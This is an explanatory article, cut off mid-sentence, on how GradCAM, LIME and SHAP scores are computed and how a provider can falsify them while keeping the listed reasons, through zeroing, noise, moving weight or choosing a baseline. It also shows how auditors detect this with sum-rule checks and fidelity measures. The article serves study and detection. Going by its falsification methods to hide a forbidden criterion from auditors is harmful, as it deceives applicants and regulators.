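# Altered scores in GradCAM, LIME and SHAP explanations: how relevance and confidence can be falsified and how this is detected

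## What do the scores in a GradCAM, LIME or SHAP explanation mean?

A machine-learning model turns an input into a prediction, such as a loan application into a credit score or a photograph into the label "cat". A large neural network or a combination of hundreds of decision trees does this through so many small computations that nobody can tell from the model itself why it made a particular prediction. An *attribution algorithm* is a separate program that helps explain the prediction. It takes a trained model and one input and computes a number for how much each part of the input counted. GradCAM, LIME and SHAP are widely used attribution algorithms that date from 2016 and 2017.

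*Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) points out that European data-protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. But whoever owes the explanation may not want to give a true one. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) argues that a bank that refuses a loan has an incentive to return an explanation nobody can contest, because the applicant could use a revealing one in court to prove discrimination. If the bank also runs the attribution algorithm, it can list the right features and attach false scores to them. Recognising a false score requires knowing how the true one is computed.

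A *feature* is one input to a model, such as an applicant's income, a word or an image region. A feature's *relevance score* is the number that the explanation algorithm gives it, and an explanation's *reasons* are the features it lists as having affected the decision. The *provider* runs the model and issues the explanation, and the *auditor* checks whether the explanation is truthful. A *truthful score* is the score that the stated algorithm, with its stated settings, gives for the model that made the decision. Such a score can still give a poor picture of the model, because "truthful" here means only that the score was computed honestly.

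### Relevance and confidence

Suppose a bank scores applicants with this formula:

score = 50 + 20·income − 10·debt − 30·postcode

Each feature is either 0 or 1. Income is 1 if the applicant earns above a threshold, debt is 1 if the applicant already owes money, and postcode is 1 if the address is in a district that the bank marks down. An applicant's score is 30 if all three features are 1 and 50 if all three are 0.

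In the usual convention, which Schneider and colleagues follow, a positive relevance score means that the feature supports the decision, a negative score means that it supports another decision, and zero means that the decision does not depend on it. This reading of zero needs some correction for each algorithm. In the loan example, the explanation is for the credit score, so a positive relevance score means that the feature raised the credit score, and a negative one means that the feature lowered it.

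A *confidence score* is the probability that a model assigns to its own prediction. The bank could calculate one with a fixed curve that converts credit score points into a probability of repayment. An applicant with only debt and an applicant with a good income and a bad postcode both score 40, so the curve gives them the same confidence. Relative to the applicant with three zeros, the first applicant's shortfall of 10 points comes entirely from debt, while the second's comes from +20 for income and −30 for postcode. Because confidence is a single number for the whole prediction, nobody can work out the relevance scores from it. Large relevance scores also do not make a prediction likely to be right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, its 90% predictions come true nine times in ten, and attribution algorithms do not address this.

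Relevance scores are directly related to confidence scores when an attribution algorithm explains the confidence score itself, as LIME usually does with classifiers. A relevance score of 0.15 then represents about fifteen percentage points of probability. GradCAM instead uses the raw class score, which a network computes before a final step, the softmax, converts the raw scores of all classes into probabilities.

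### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on the Shapley value, a 1953 formula for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the proceeds are the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its output for a reference input, the *baseline*.

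A trained model needs a value for every feature, so nobody can simply take one out. SHAP removes a feature by putting the baseline's value in its place, as Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues explain in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022). Write *v(S)* for the model's output when the features in the set *S* have the applicant's values and all others have the baseline's. With *F* for the set of all features, the SHAP score of feature *i* is

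$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature *i* is added to the features in *S*. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The score is therefore the average change in output when *i* is switched from its baseline to its actual value, taken over every possible order of switching the features one at a time.

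For the applicant with 1 on all three features, and the applicant with three zeros as baseline, the calculation for income looks like this:

| Features already switched | Score without income | Score with income | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | 70 | +20 | 2/6 |
| debt | 40 | 60 | +20 | 1/6 |
| postcode | 20 | 40 | +20 | 1/6 |
| debt and postcode | 10 | 30 | +20 | 2/6 |

The weighted average is +20. The same procedure gives −10 for debt and −30 for postcode. Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut for linear models like this one when the features are independent. Each score is the feature's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average in the reference data. With a baseline of zeros, the scores are the coefficients.

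The three scores sum to −20, and 30 − 50 is also −20. This is the SHAP sum rule:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(\text{baseline})$$

It holds for every model because the successive changes in any one ordering lead from the baseline's output to the applicant's output. They therefore add up to the difference between the two outputs, and averaging over orderings keeps that total.

Averaging over orderings matters only when features interact. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use a model that multiplies two features, f = x₁·x₂, at the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0). Switching one feature from 0 to 1 leaves the product at 0, and then switching the other raises it to 1. Each feature is switched last in half of the orderings, so each gets a score of ½.

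With real data, a feature can raise the prediction in some orders and lower it in others. The lecture slides of the course Interpretable Machine Learning use a model of bike rentals that predicts 2,573 for one observation, against an average of 4,515. Humidity raises the prediction by 120 when it comes before the other features and by 91 when only windspeed precedes it. It lowers the prediction by 27 when only temperature precedes it and by 50 when both do. Weighting these changes by 2/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/6 gives humidity a score of +34. Temperature scores −1,654 and windspeed −322, so the three scores sum to −1,942, the difference between the prediction and the average, as the rule requires. The +34 is correct, but it doesn't show that humidity worked in both directions.

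Lundberg and Lee also proved that only this way of sharing out the difference has three properties at once. The scores add up to the output, a feature missing from the input scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes the same or more, whatever the other features are. The proof determines the scores only once someone has defined what a missing feature is. Lundberg and Lee's own definition uses the model's expected output given the features that are present. According to Sarpong and Commey, swapping in baseline values without regard to the other features gives the same scores in general only if the features are statistically independent. The SHAP score of a postcode therefore depends on the baseline and the definition of absence, and a provider who changes either can change the score.

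A feature can score 0 for one case even though the model uses it in others. The applicant who has debt and nothing else gets a postcode score of 0 because that applicant's postcode equals the baseline's, but the model still takes 30 points off anyone from the other district. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* gives the example of a flat with a predicted price of €300,000, against an average of €310,000. The flat gets +€30,000 for a nearby park, +€10,000 for its size, −€50,000 for a ban on cats and €0 for being on the second floor. Being on the second floor does not move this flat's predicted price away from the average, but a ground-floor flat might have a different score.

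In practice the baseline is often a set of inputs, the *background data*, and the score is the average over them. The f(baseline) in the sum rule is then the model's average output on the background data.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is based on the observation that a complicated model may behave almost like a straight line close to one particular input (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). LIME finds such a line and reports its slopes as its scores.

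It begins by describing the input as a list of parts that can be present or absent: words in a text, or patches of similar pixels in an image. Then it makes variations of the input by leaving out random parts (for an image, by greying out patches) and runs the model on every variation. Each variation *z* gets a weight that shrinks with its distance *D* from the original *x*:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

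The width σ determines how far "nearby" extends. Finally LIME fits a linear model *g* to the outputs, choosing the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here Ω penalizes complexity, which keeps the explanation short. The coefficients of *g* are the relevance scores. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any classifier. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache have positive scores, and the absence of fatigue has a negative one.

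LIME would generate variations of the loan applicant, such as one with a good postcode, who scores 60, and one without the income, who scores 10. All of these points lie exactly on the bank's formula, so given enough different variations, the best-fitting linear model without a penalty is that formula. LIME then reports +20, −10 and −30, the same scores as SHAP.

The penalty can disturb this agreement, and implementations differ in how they apply it. Ribeiro and colleagues first use a penalised regression, the Lasso, to select at most *K* features, and then refit the coefficients of those features without the penalty. Yadav and colleagues describe a version that reports the largest coefficients straight from the penalised fit, which are slightly too small. Fitting the loan formula to all eight possible applicants with equal weights, an intercept, and a penalty equal to the sum of the absolute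 coefficients moves every score a quarter of a point towards zero, to +19.75, −9.75 and −29.75. The limit on the number of features can remove a score entirely. With *K* = 2, the explanation omits debt, the weakest of the three features, although it took 10 points off the applicant's total. A missing or zero score in LIME may thus mean only that the explanation had reached its limit of *K* features.

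LIME and SHAP give different scores when the model is nonlinear. If LIME explains the product x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), uses each of the four possible inputs once and halves the weight for every feature that is switched off, the weights are 1 for (1, 1), ½ for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and ¼ for (0, 0). The best linear fit then has a coefficient of ⅔ for each feature and an intercept of −4/9. The two scores sum to 4/3, although the model's output rises by only 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 1). At (1, 1), the input being explained, the linear fit gives 8/9 and the model gives 1. These differences are expected because LIME minimises the weighted error over the whole neighbourhood, and the resulting fit need not match the model at any particular point.

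Lundberg and Lee turned this difference into a method. They call LIME's choices of weights and penalty heuristic, and show that one specific choice makes the same regression return Shapley values. The penalty goes, and a set of |z| features out of *M* gets the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

This weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the line must pass through the baseline's output and the actual output. On the product model, each score drops from ⅔ to ½, and the scores add up to 1 again. The resulting procedure, KernelSHAP, is the version of SHAP that works with any model.

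### GradCAM

GradCAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping), which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), needs access to the inside of the model. It is normally used on convolutional neural networks, the classic design for image recognition, but Schneider and colleagues apply it to text, where the features are words. A convolutional layer consists of many channels. Each channel has learned to detect some visual pattern, and its *activation map* is a grid of numbers showing how strongly the pattern is present at each position. GradCAM normally uses the last convolutional layer because its patterns are the most meaningful, such as parts of objects, and its maps still show where in the image they occur.

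The algorithm first computes gradients: for every cell of every map, how fast the raw score of the chosen class would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. It averages the gradients over all *Z* positions of a channel, which leaves one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here *y* is the class score and *Aᵏ* the activation map of channel *k*. GradCAM then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together, and replaces every negative number by zero, an operation with the name ReLU:

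$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

A small network with two channels and three positions illustrates the steps. Its maps are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1), and their weights are 2 and −1. Multiplying each map by its weight gives (2, 0, 4) and (0, −3, −1), which add up to (2, −3, 3). The last step sets the negative value to 0, so GradCAM reports (2, 0, 3).

The stated algorithm produces the zero in the middle, so the zero has not been falsified. Yet that position, with a value of −3, counted as heavily against the class as the third position counted in favour. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values on purpose. They argue that such positions probably belong to other objects in the picture, and that without the ReLU the maps sometimes highlight more than the class in question and locate it less well. This is sensible for finding the cat in a photograph, but it suits a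 question like "what counted against this applicant?" much less, because evidence against a class and the absence of any evidence look the same on the map.

The averaging step is more troublesome. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, show that it can make GradCAM highlight places that the model did not use. The miniature network can reproduce this effect if the gradients of the first channel are (6, 0, 0), which still average 2, and those of the second channel are −1 everywhere. GradCAM's output remains (2, 0, 3). But multiplying each activation by its own gradient and adding the results across channels gives (6, −3, −1), so the third position, the brightest on the map, slightly lowered the class score.

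Draelos and Carin propose HiResCAM, which multiplies each feature map by its gradients cell by cell. For networks that end in a single fully connected layer, they prove that these products are the terms the network adds up to get the class score. In one of their examples, GradCAM suggests that a model recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, whereas HiResCAM shows that other parts of the image contributed. The two methods agree if the network averages each map before a final linear layer, since all gradients within a channel are then equal. For other networks, GradCAM's calculation may misplace the evidence even if nobody has altered the scores.

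### Sums, sampling and display

The three kinds of score look alike on a bar chart or a heat map, but they do not permit the same arithmetic.

| Algorithm | Do the scores add up? | Do they depend on random sampling? | Does the display rescale them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Yes, to f(x) − f(baseline) | In most versions for general models; not in exact calculations with fixed background data | No need: they have the unit of the model's output |
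| LIME | Only to the fitted line's output minus its intercept | Yes | No need: they have the unit of the model's output |
| GradCAM | No | No | Yes, usually to a range from 0 to 1 |

After the ReLU, the values in a GradCAM map no longer add up to the class score. If all gradients in a channel are equal and the last layer is linear, the values before the ReLU, (2, −3, 3), add up to 2, which is the class score apart from a constant. The ReLU changes them to (2, 0, 3), whose sum of 5 corresponds to nothing in the model. The display then removes the scale as well. Draelos and Carin describe stretching the map to the range from 0 to 1 as standard practice. This turns both (2, 0, 3) and (20, 0, 30) into about (0.67, 0, 1). The brightest region of a GradCAM image is therefore only the strongest region in that image, and comparing its brightness with that of another image is meaningless. The image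 also looks more precise than the calculation is. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software enlarges to the size of the photograph.

SHAP uses random sampling because the exact formula needs the model's output for every subset of features. Three features have eight subsets and twenty have more than a million, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about twenty features. Beyond that, KernelSHAP evaluates a random selection of subsets. The background data can also be sampled randomly. Laberge and colleagues note that some explainers in the SHAP software library draw 100 rows at random if the data set has more. TreeSHAP, a version for decision trees, calculates the scores exactly once the background data are fixed. KernelSHAP's regression fixes the total of the scores, so for given background data, the random choice of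 subsets can move points from one feature to another while the sum stays correct.

LIME draws new random variations for each run; Ribeiro and colleagues mention 5,000 of them for one explanation. This doesn't affect the scores for the loan formula, because every draw with enough different applicants leads to the same line. On a curved model, however, two unaltered runs can give an applicant's postcode different scores. The correct score is then a single number only if the stated settings include the sample itself or the random seed that generates it. Otherwise it is a range, whose width depends on the number of samples and how sharply the model curves near the applicant.

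## How can scores be falsified while the listed reasons stay the same?

The simplest way to falsify a score is *direct alteration*, which means computing the score honestly and then changing the number before anyone else sees it. (In *indirect alteration*, the provider changes the algorithm's settings or data so that it computes a different score.) The loan applicant with a good income, a debt and a bad postcode has SHAP scores of +20, −10 and −30. A bank that does not want to admit that it marks down a district could report +20, −40 and 0 instead. The applicant would see the three features that the model really uses, next to a correct credit score, and would believe that the debt was the problem.

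### Decisions, reasons and scores

Besides the scores, a provider can lie about the decision or the reasons for it. A bank employee might tell an applicant that the model refused a loan it had approved, or the bank might name a reason that played no part. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an explanation that cites "employment stability" although the credit model does not use it. Anyone with a list of the model's inputs can refute an invented reason like this, but the list does not reveal a false score for a feature that the model does use.

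Schneider and colleagues sort the possibilities by whether the decision is true and whether the explanation is true. They call a decision true if it matches that of a reference model whose developers aimed only at accuracy. They call an explanation true if it matches what a trusted attribution algorithm gives for the model in use and the decision reported. In the loan example, the four combinations could look like this:

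| | True decision | False decision |
|---|---|---|
| **True explanation** | The model refuses the applicant who scores 30. The bank reports +20, −10 and −30. | The model approves an applicant with a good income and a debt, who scores 60. An employee reports a refusal and points to the debt, which did cost 10 points. |
| **False explanation** | The model refuses the applicant who scores 30. The bank reports +20, −40 and 0. | The employee reports a refusal to the applicant who scores 60 and claims that the debt cost 40 points. |

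A "true" score can still describe an unfair decision. If a bank marks down applicants from a certain district and reports the −30 they received for it, both the decision and the explanation are reported truthfully.

It is easy to give a true explanation for a false decision, because an attribution algorithm computes scores for whichever decision it is asked to explain. Schneider and colleagues use film reviews that a model classifies as positive or negative. One reviewer calls a film "enjoyable" but also complains that an actor was "grossly miscast". GradCAM can find the words in this review that support "positive" or those that support "negative". A truthful explanation is therefore no evidence that the model made the decision it explains.

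The same three researchers extended the typology in a journal article, *Deceptive XAI* (2024). The relevant case for falsified scores is a true decision with a false explanation that uses only real features. Schneider and colleagues exclude invented features from their study and treat the remaining falsehoods as overstating or understating a real feature. They treat setting its score to zero as an extreme understatement and reversing its sign as a more extreme one.

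### Editing the numbers

Other researchers have built false explanations from scratch with elaborate algorithms. Schneider and colleagues instead edit the truthful explanation, which takes much less work and gives a result close to what the recipient expects to see. They assume that people find the truth most convincing, since any deception must contain a reason that somebody could recognise as faulty. That assumption is doubtful for loans, because many applicants would find it more plausible that a debt lowered their score by 40 points than that their address lowered it by 30.

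One of their two operations is zeroing. The provider picks a set *V* of feature values, such as all words that reveal a person's gender, and reports a score of 0 wherever one of them occurs. With *H\*ᵢ* for the truthful score of feature *i* and *Hᵢ* for the reported one:

$$H_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x_i \in V \\ H^*_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A provider that applies this rule to everyone still issues many truthful explanations, because some of the scores were already zero. If the bank sets the postcode score to zero for everyone, every applicant from the favoured district still gets a correct explanation. Schneider and colleagues measure the size of an omission as the summed relevance of the zeroed words over all explanations in the data set, as a share of the total.

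The other operation adds noise. The provider multiplies each score by a random factor, with a fresh draw for every feature and every input:

$$H_i = H^*_i\,(1 + r_i), \qquad r_i \text{ uniform in } [-k, k]$$

If *k* is below 1, no score changes sign and a zero stays a zero. The explanation therefore keeps the same reasons and directions, and only the sizes of the scores are wrong. With *k* = 0.5, postcode's score of −30 becomes a value between −45 and −15, and income's +20 becomes a value between +10 and +30. Income can then look like the strongest feature even though postcode actually was.

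A provider can also scale all scores by a constant, reverse their signs, or move weight from one feature to another. Here is what each of these does to the applicant who scores 30:

| Alteration | Income | Debt | Postcode | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +20 | −10 | −30 | −20 |
| Zeroing postcode | +20 | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| Noise (r = 0.3, −0.4, −0.1) | +26 | −6 | −27 | −7 |
| Halving every score | +10 | −5 | −15 | −10 |
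| Reversing every sign | −20 | +10 | +30 | +20 |
| Moving postcode's score to debt | +20 | −40 | 0 | −20 |

A feature whose score has been falsified to zero remains a listed reason only if the explanation lists every input. A table of all inputs still shows postcode, with a 0 beside it. A list of the strongest features omits it, and a text with the important words highlighted leaves it unmarked, so in these formats the provider has also concealed a reason.

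SHAP offers some protection, as the last column of the table shows. By the sum rule, the scores must add up to the applicant's output of 30 minus the baseline output of 50, or −20. Zeroing postcode changes the total to +10, so anyone who knows the two outputs can see that something is wrong without knowing anything else about the model. Noise, halving and sign reversal fail the same check. However, the person checking needs to get the baseline output from a source other than the explanation, because a provider who also misstates that output can make any total look correct.

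Moving the −30 to debt passes the sum check because the total stays the same. The rule fixes only that total, so two of three scores, or forty-nine of fifty, can be chosen freely. An auditor can therefore detect an error or a falsification from a wrong sum, but learns very little about the individual scores from a correct one.

SHAP allows one more check on the moved score. When the baseline is a single input, a feature that has the same value in the applicant's data and in the baseline must score 0. An applicant whose only disadvantage is the postcode has truthful scores of 0, 0 and −30. If the bank moves the −30 to debt here too, it tells someone without debt that debt lowered their result by 30 points. That applicant can spot the falsehood at once, but the applicant who does have a debt can't.

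### LIME and GradCAM have no total to check

LIME's scores add up to the output of the fitted line minus its intercept. Both numbers come from a fit that only the provider has seen. An outsider knows the model's output, but the line's output can differ from it even when nobody has altered the scores. For example, LIME limited to two features and fitted to all eight possible applicants with equal weights drops debt and gives an intercept of 45, +20 for income and −30 for postcode. For the applicant with all three features, the intercept and scores add up to 35, although the model's output is 30.

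Now suppose the provider fits all three features and then sets the postcode score to zero. The intercept is 50, so the line appears to give 50 + 20 − 10 = 60, which is 30 points too high. A discrepancy that large is reason to question the explanation. But no general threshold separates falsification from an honest misfit, because the size of an honest misfit depends on how curved the model is near the applicant. An outsider therefore can't use the discrepancy as a test as strict as SHAP's.

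GradCAM scores are even harder to check, because the ReLU and the rescaling leave no meaningful total. A region may be dark because the model ignored it, because it counted against the class, or because the provider erased it, and these cases look the same. Erasing a region can also change how the others look. The small network from the previous section had a map of (2, 0, 3), which displays as about (0.67, 0, 1). If the provider zeroes the strongest position before rescaling, the image becomes (1, 0, 0), and the second-brightest region becomes the brightest. Halving every score doesn't change the image, because the rescaling undoes it.

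### Measuring how far a false explanation is from the truth

*Explanation fidelity*, as Schneider and colleagues define it, compares the reported scores with the truthful ones:

$$f_O = 1 - \frac{\lVert H^* - H \rVert}{\lVert H^* \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a list of scores. The definition doesn't specify how to measure length, but the usual choice is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares. The truthful scores then have length √(20² + 10² + 30²) ≈ 37.4. Setting the postcode score to zero changes one score by 30, so the fidelity is 1 − 30/37.4 ≈ 0.20. Moving the −30 to debt changes two scores by 30 each, so the difference has length √(30² + 30²) ≈ 42.4 and the fidelity is 1 − 42.4/37.4 ≈ −0.13.

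So moving, which passes the sum rule, is further from the truth than zeroing, which fails it. The order is the same with absolute values in place of squares, where zeroing gets 0.5 and moving gets 0. A norm that counts only the largest single error gives both 0, so it can't separate them.

Fidelity has a maximum of 1 but no minimum, and it is negative whenever the errors are larger than the truthful scores. An explanation that gives every feature a score of zero has a fidelity of exactly 0, so by this measure the bank's moved scores, with their negative fidelity, are worse than no information. For noise, the root-mean-square error is *k*/√3 of the truthful length. When *k* = 0.5, fidelity is therefore typically about 0.71 and never less than 0.5. Fidelity is undefined for an applicant whose truthful scores are all zero, because the formula then divides by zero.

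Explanation fidelity compares an explanation's scores with the truthful scores for the *reported* decision. If an employee changes an approval to a refusal and attaches the truthful scores for a refusal, the explanation therefore gets a perfect fidelity of 1.

Schneider and colleagues have another measure, *decision fidelity*, for whether somebody could work out the decision from the explanation:

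$$f_D = -L\bigl(g(X, H),\, Y\bigr)$$

Here *g* is a classifier that predicts the correct decision *Y*, and the loss *L* is 0 if the prediction is correct and 1 if it is wrong. An explanation can reach the best possible value, 0, without mentioning everything the model uses. In a hiring system that takes gender into account, a particular candidate's qualifications may be enough to determine the decision, and an explanation that lists only those is still enough to predict it correctly.

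Consistent distortion can leave decision fidelity perfect. Suppose the bank always halves the income score, triples the debt score and divides the postcode score by three. Our applicant gets +10, −30 and −10, and is led to believe that debt did three times as much harm as postcode, when the opposite is true. A classifier trained on enough of these explanations can learn the three factors, undo them, add up the restored scores and predict a refusal whenever the total is below −5, which makes every prediction correct. The explanation fidelity of these scores is 0.20, the same as for zeroing postcode.

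Applying each alteration to all eight possible applicants shows how little the two measures have to do with each other. The last column gives the number of decisions that the best possible classifier gets right from the scores alone:

| Alteration | Explanation fidelity for the applicant who scores 30 | Decisions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8 of 8 |
| Noise, as above | 0.79 | 8 of 8 |
| Halving every score | 0.50 | 8 of 8 |
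| Zeroing postcode | 0.20 | 5 of 8 |
| Income × ½, debt × 3, postcode × ⅓ | 0.20 | 8 of 8 |
| Moving postcode's score to debt | −0.13 | 8 of 8 |
| Reversing every sign | −1 | 8 of 8 |

Zeroing does damage here because it gives different applicants the same explanation. An applicant with no income, no debt and a good postcode scores 50 and gets the loan, while one who differs only in postcode scores 20 and is refused. Both receive the explanation 0, 0, 0, so no classifier can use that explanation to tell them apart. None of the other alterations makes two applicants indistinguishable. Even reversing the signs does not harm a classifier, because it learns the reversed relationship.

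The last column assumes that the classifier sees only the scores. In the formula it also receives the input *X*, so it could ignore the explanation and predict the decision from the applicant's data. When Schneider and colleagues trained classifiers on explanations of texts, some did well by focusing on the text and ignoring the scores. The researchers had to redesign the network to tie the scores to the text.

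Explanation fidelity is the measure that matters to an applicant who receives one explanation, because the applicant has not seen the many other cases from which a classifier could learn that this bank triples its debt scores. But the applicant cannot calculate fidelity, because the formula includes the truthful scores, and computing those requires the model or a good copy of it.

### Why a provider might do this

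The motive that researchers discuss most is hiding the use of a forbidden criterion. Schneider and colleagues point out that insurers in some countries are not allowed to use an applicant's state of health, even though it would help them predict costs. An insurer that used it anyway would want the explanation to give it a score of zero. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, call this *fairwashing*, which means making an unfair model look fair. The provider only needs to alter one feature's score and can leave most of the explanation truthful.

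A provider with trade secrets has a different problem, since every accurate explanation reveals a little of the model. Martens and colleagues give the example of a bank that reveals its threshold by telling applicants they would have got the loan with an income above $3,000. Their other example is a card company that teaches fraudsters to avoid round sums by explaining that it flagged a payment because the amount was exactly $500. Noise seems to be the natural remedy, and Schneider and colleagues propose it to prevent others from reconstructing the model.

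Random factors protect the secret poorly if the model is simple, because they average out to 1. With *k* = 0.5, a competitor who averages the debt scores from the explanations of 100 applicants with debts will typically come within about 0.3 points of the true score of −10. On a complicated model, the true scores vary from person to person, so averaging reveals less. In either case, the bank could protect the secret openly by publishing rounded scores or ranges and saying that it does so.

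People may also falsify explanations to defend a decision. Schneider and colleagues imagine a bank employee who refuses a loan out of personal dislike and blames the model, and a doctor who gives the best treatment to well-paying patients and tells the others that the system recommended the easier one. Both need a false decision and an explanation that supports it. A manufacturer whose self-driving car has crashed may need only false or selective scores that shift weight from the brakes to the state of the road.

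Goethals and colleagues add profit and ideology as motives. A platform might favour explanations it can sell advertising next to. For example, it could tell a rejected job applicant that they lacked Python skills and show them an advertisement for a Python course. An organisation that wants stricter immigration rules could emphasise language skills and downplay government support when explaining a model that predicts integration. Providers with good intentions might also avoid explanations that reinforce a stereotype, but Goethals and colleagues doubt that unregulated companies should make that choice.

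All of these are hypothetical, and nobody appears to have documented a deployed system whose provider altered SHAP, LIME or GradCAM scores. The closest known case involves reasons that people made up. In November 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, ordered Citi to pay $25.9 million for discriminating against credit card applicants whose surnames suggested Armenian descent. According to the bureau, Citi did this from 2015 through 2021 and gave false reasons to people it had refused. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) treats the inaccurate reasons as a violation of federal law separate from the discrimination. Rohit Chopra, the bureau's director, said in prepared remarks that some of these applicants fully met the criteria for approval, and that Citi made the refusals look like the applicants' own fault.

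This shows that a large lender had the motive and acted on it for years, but not how often providers falsify computed scores. Martens and colleagues write that researchers still have to study how common and how severe bad explanations are. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of honesty, since a recipient who sees only a false score cannot easily tell that it is false.

### Deception, error and honest scores that mislead

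A reported score can differ from the truthful one by accident. An engineer might run the explanation on last month's version of the model, or mix up two columns so that debt receives postcode's score. The resulting score would be just as false, and its explanation fidelity just as low, as if the bank had edited it. Comparing scores therefore can't show whether the provider meant to deceive.

A score can also be exactly what the algorithm should give and still mislead its reader. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives an example using a model with two features, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 whenever x₁ is 1, and otherwise it outputs twice x₂. The input is (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0).

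| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Switching x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 if x₁ is switched first, but lowers it from 2 to 1 if x₂ has already been switched. SHAP averages the two changes, so x₁ gets a score of 0. Switching x₂ first raises the output from 0 to 2, and switching it after x₁ changes nothing, so x₂ gets a score of 1. The scores add up to 1, as the sum rule requires. Yet as long as x₁ stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of x₂. A reader who takes a score of 0 to mean that a feature played no part will wrongly conclude that x₂ mattered here and x₁ did not.

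The problem remains when the scores are based on an average over all possible inputs instead of a single baseline. Létoffé and colleagues also examine a small decision tree this way, and the feature that determines the prediction again scores 0, while the other scores ¼. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem can occur in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes it to SHAP's averages, which include inputs that have nothing to do with the prediction in question. In the small example, the misleading scores come from the output of 2 at (0, 1), an input with a different x₁ from the one being explained.

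In this work, scores are misleading if a relevant feature gets 0 or an irrelevant one gets a nonzero score. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some smallest possible set of features that guarantees the prediction when they keep their values and all others vary freely. Here the only such set contains just x₁.

*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) rejects the idea that an explanation method can be wrong in this way. People want simple explanations, and a simple explanation of a complicated model has to leave out some aspects of it, which is why several methods exist. On this view, SHAP correctly reports the average change over all orders of switching, whereas Létoffé and colleagues are asking which features guarantee the output.

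That seems right as far as falsification goes, because a provider who reports 0 and 1 for this model has reported the truthful scores. But those scores would still mislead a recipient who was told that zero means no dependence. Changing x₁ from 1 to 0 changes the output from 1 to 2, so an auditor might also wrongly conclude that the provider had zeroed the score of a feature that matters. Only recomputing the score would clear the provider.

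Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but changing what it is applied to. Their simplest version replaces the model's output with 1 if the prediction matches the one being explained and 0 if it does not, and runs SHAP as usual. In the example, this gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. They tested it on six small decision trees on which SHAP was already known to do badly. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the modified version did so for none. Because SHAP was known to do badly on these trees, the results are weak evidence of how common the problem is in practice. The modified version is also not guaranteed to work, because it turns every model into a yes-or-no function, and the 2023 proof still applies to such functions. A stricter version guarantees that exactly the irrelevant features score 0, but for some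 kinds of classifier it is NP-hard to compute, meaning that no known method stays fast as the model grows, even where ordinary SHAP scores are quick to calculate.

A provider who knows about such weaknesses can exploit them. Suppose a bank discovers that its model depends on postcode, but that exact SHAP gives postcode a score of zero for one group of applicants. The bank could show those zeros to a regulator as proof that postcode plays no role, without altering any of the scores. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) places this kind of conduct in a grey area between unintentional and intentional deception, where a provider wilfully ignores or exploits a method's known limitations. Intentional deception in this scheme includes fabrication, concealment and manipulation. Unintentional deception comes from the method itself or from how people read its results.

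Goethals and colleagues treat a provider as deceptive if it knows that a better explanation exists and picks the self-serving one, but not if it picks an unhelpful explanation because it doesn't know what the recipient needs. By that test, the bank with the convenient zeros is deceiving its regulator, even though its scores are not false. The engineer who mixed up two columns produced false scores without deceiving anyone.

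The explanation itself does not show what the provider knew. Tekkesinoglu warns that auditors and regulators find it hard to tell strategic misuse from a good-faith choice of method. In the Citi case, the evidence of intent was that supervisors had told employees not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines. For computed scores, the corresponding evidence would be records of which methods and settings the provider tried, what results it saw before it chose one, and whether anyone had warned it about the zeros.

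## How can the algorithm's settings change a score that nobody edits?

The bank from the loan example can make the postcode score disappear without editing anything. So far, the baseline for the applicant with a good income, a debt and a bad postcode has been an applicant with three zeros. Suppose the bank instead chooses a baseline applicant who has no good income and no debt, but who lives in the marked-down district:

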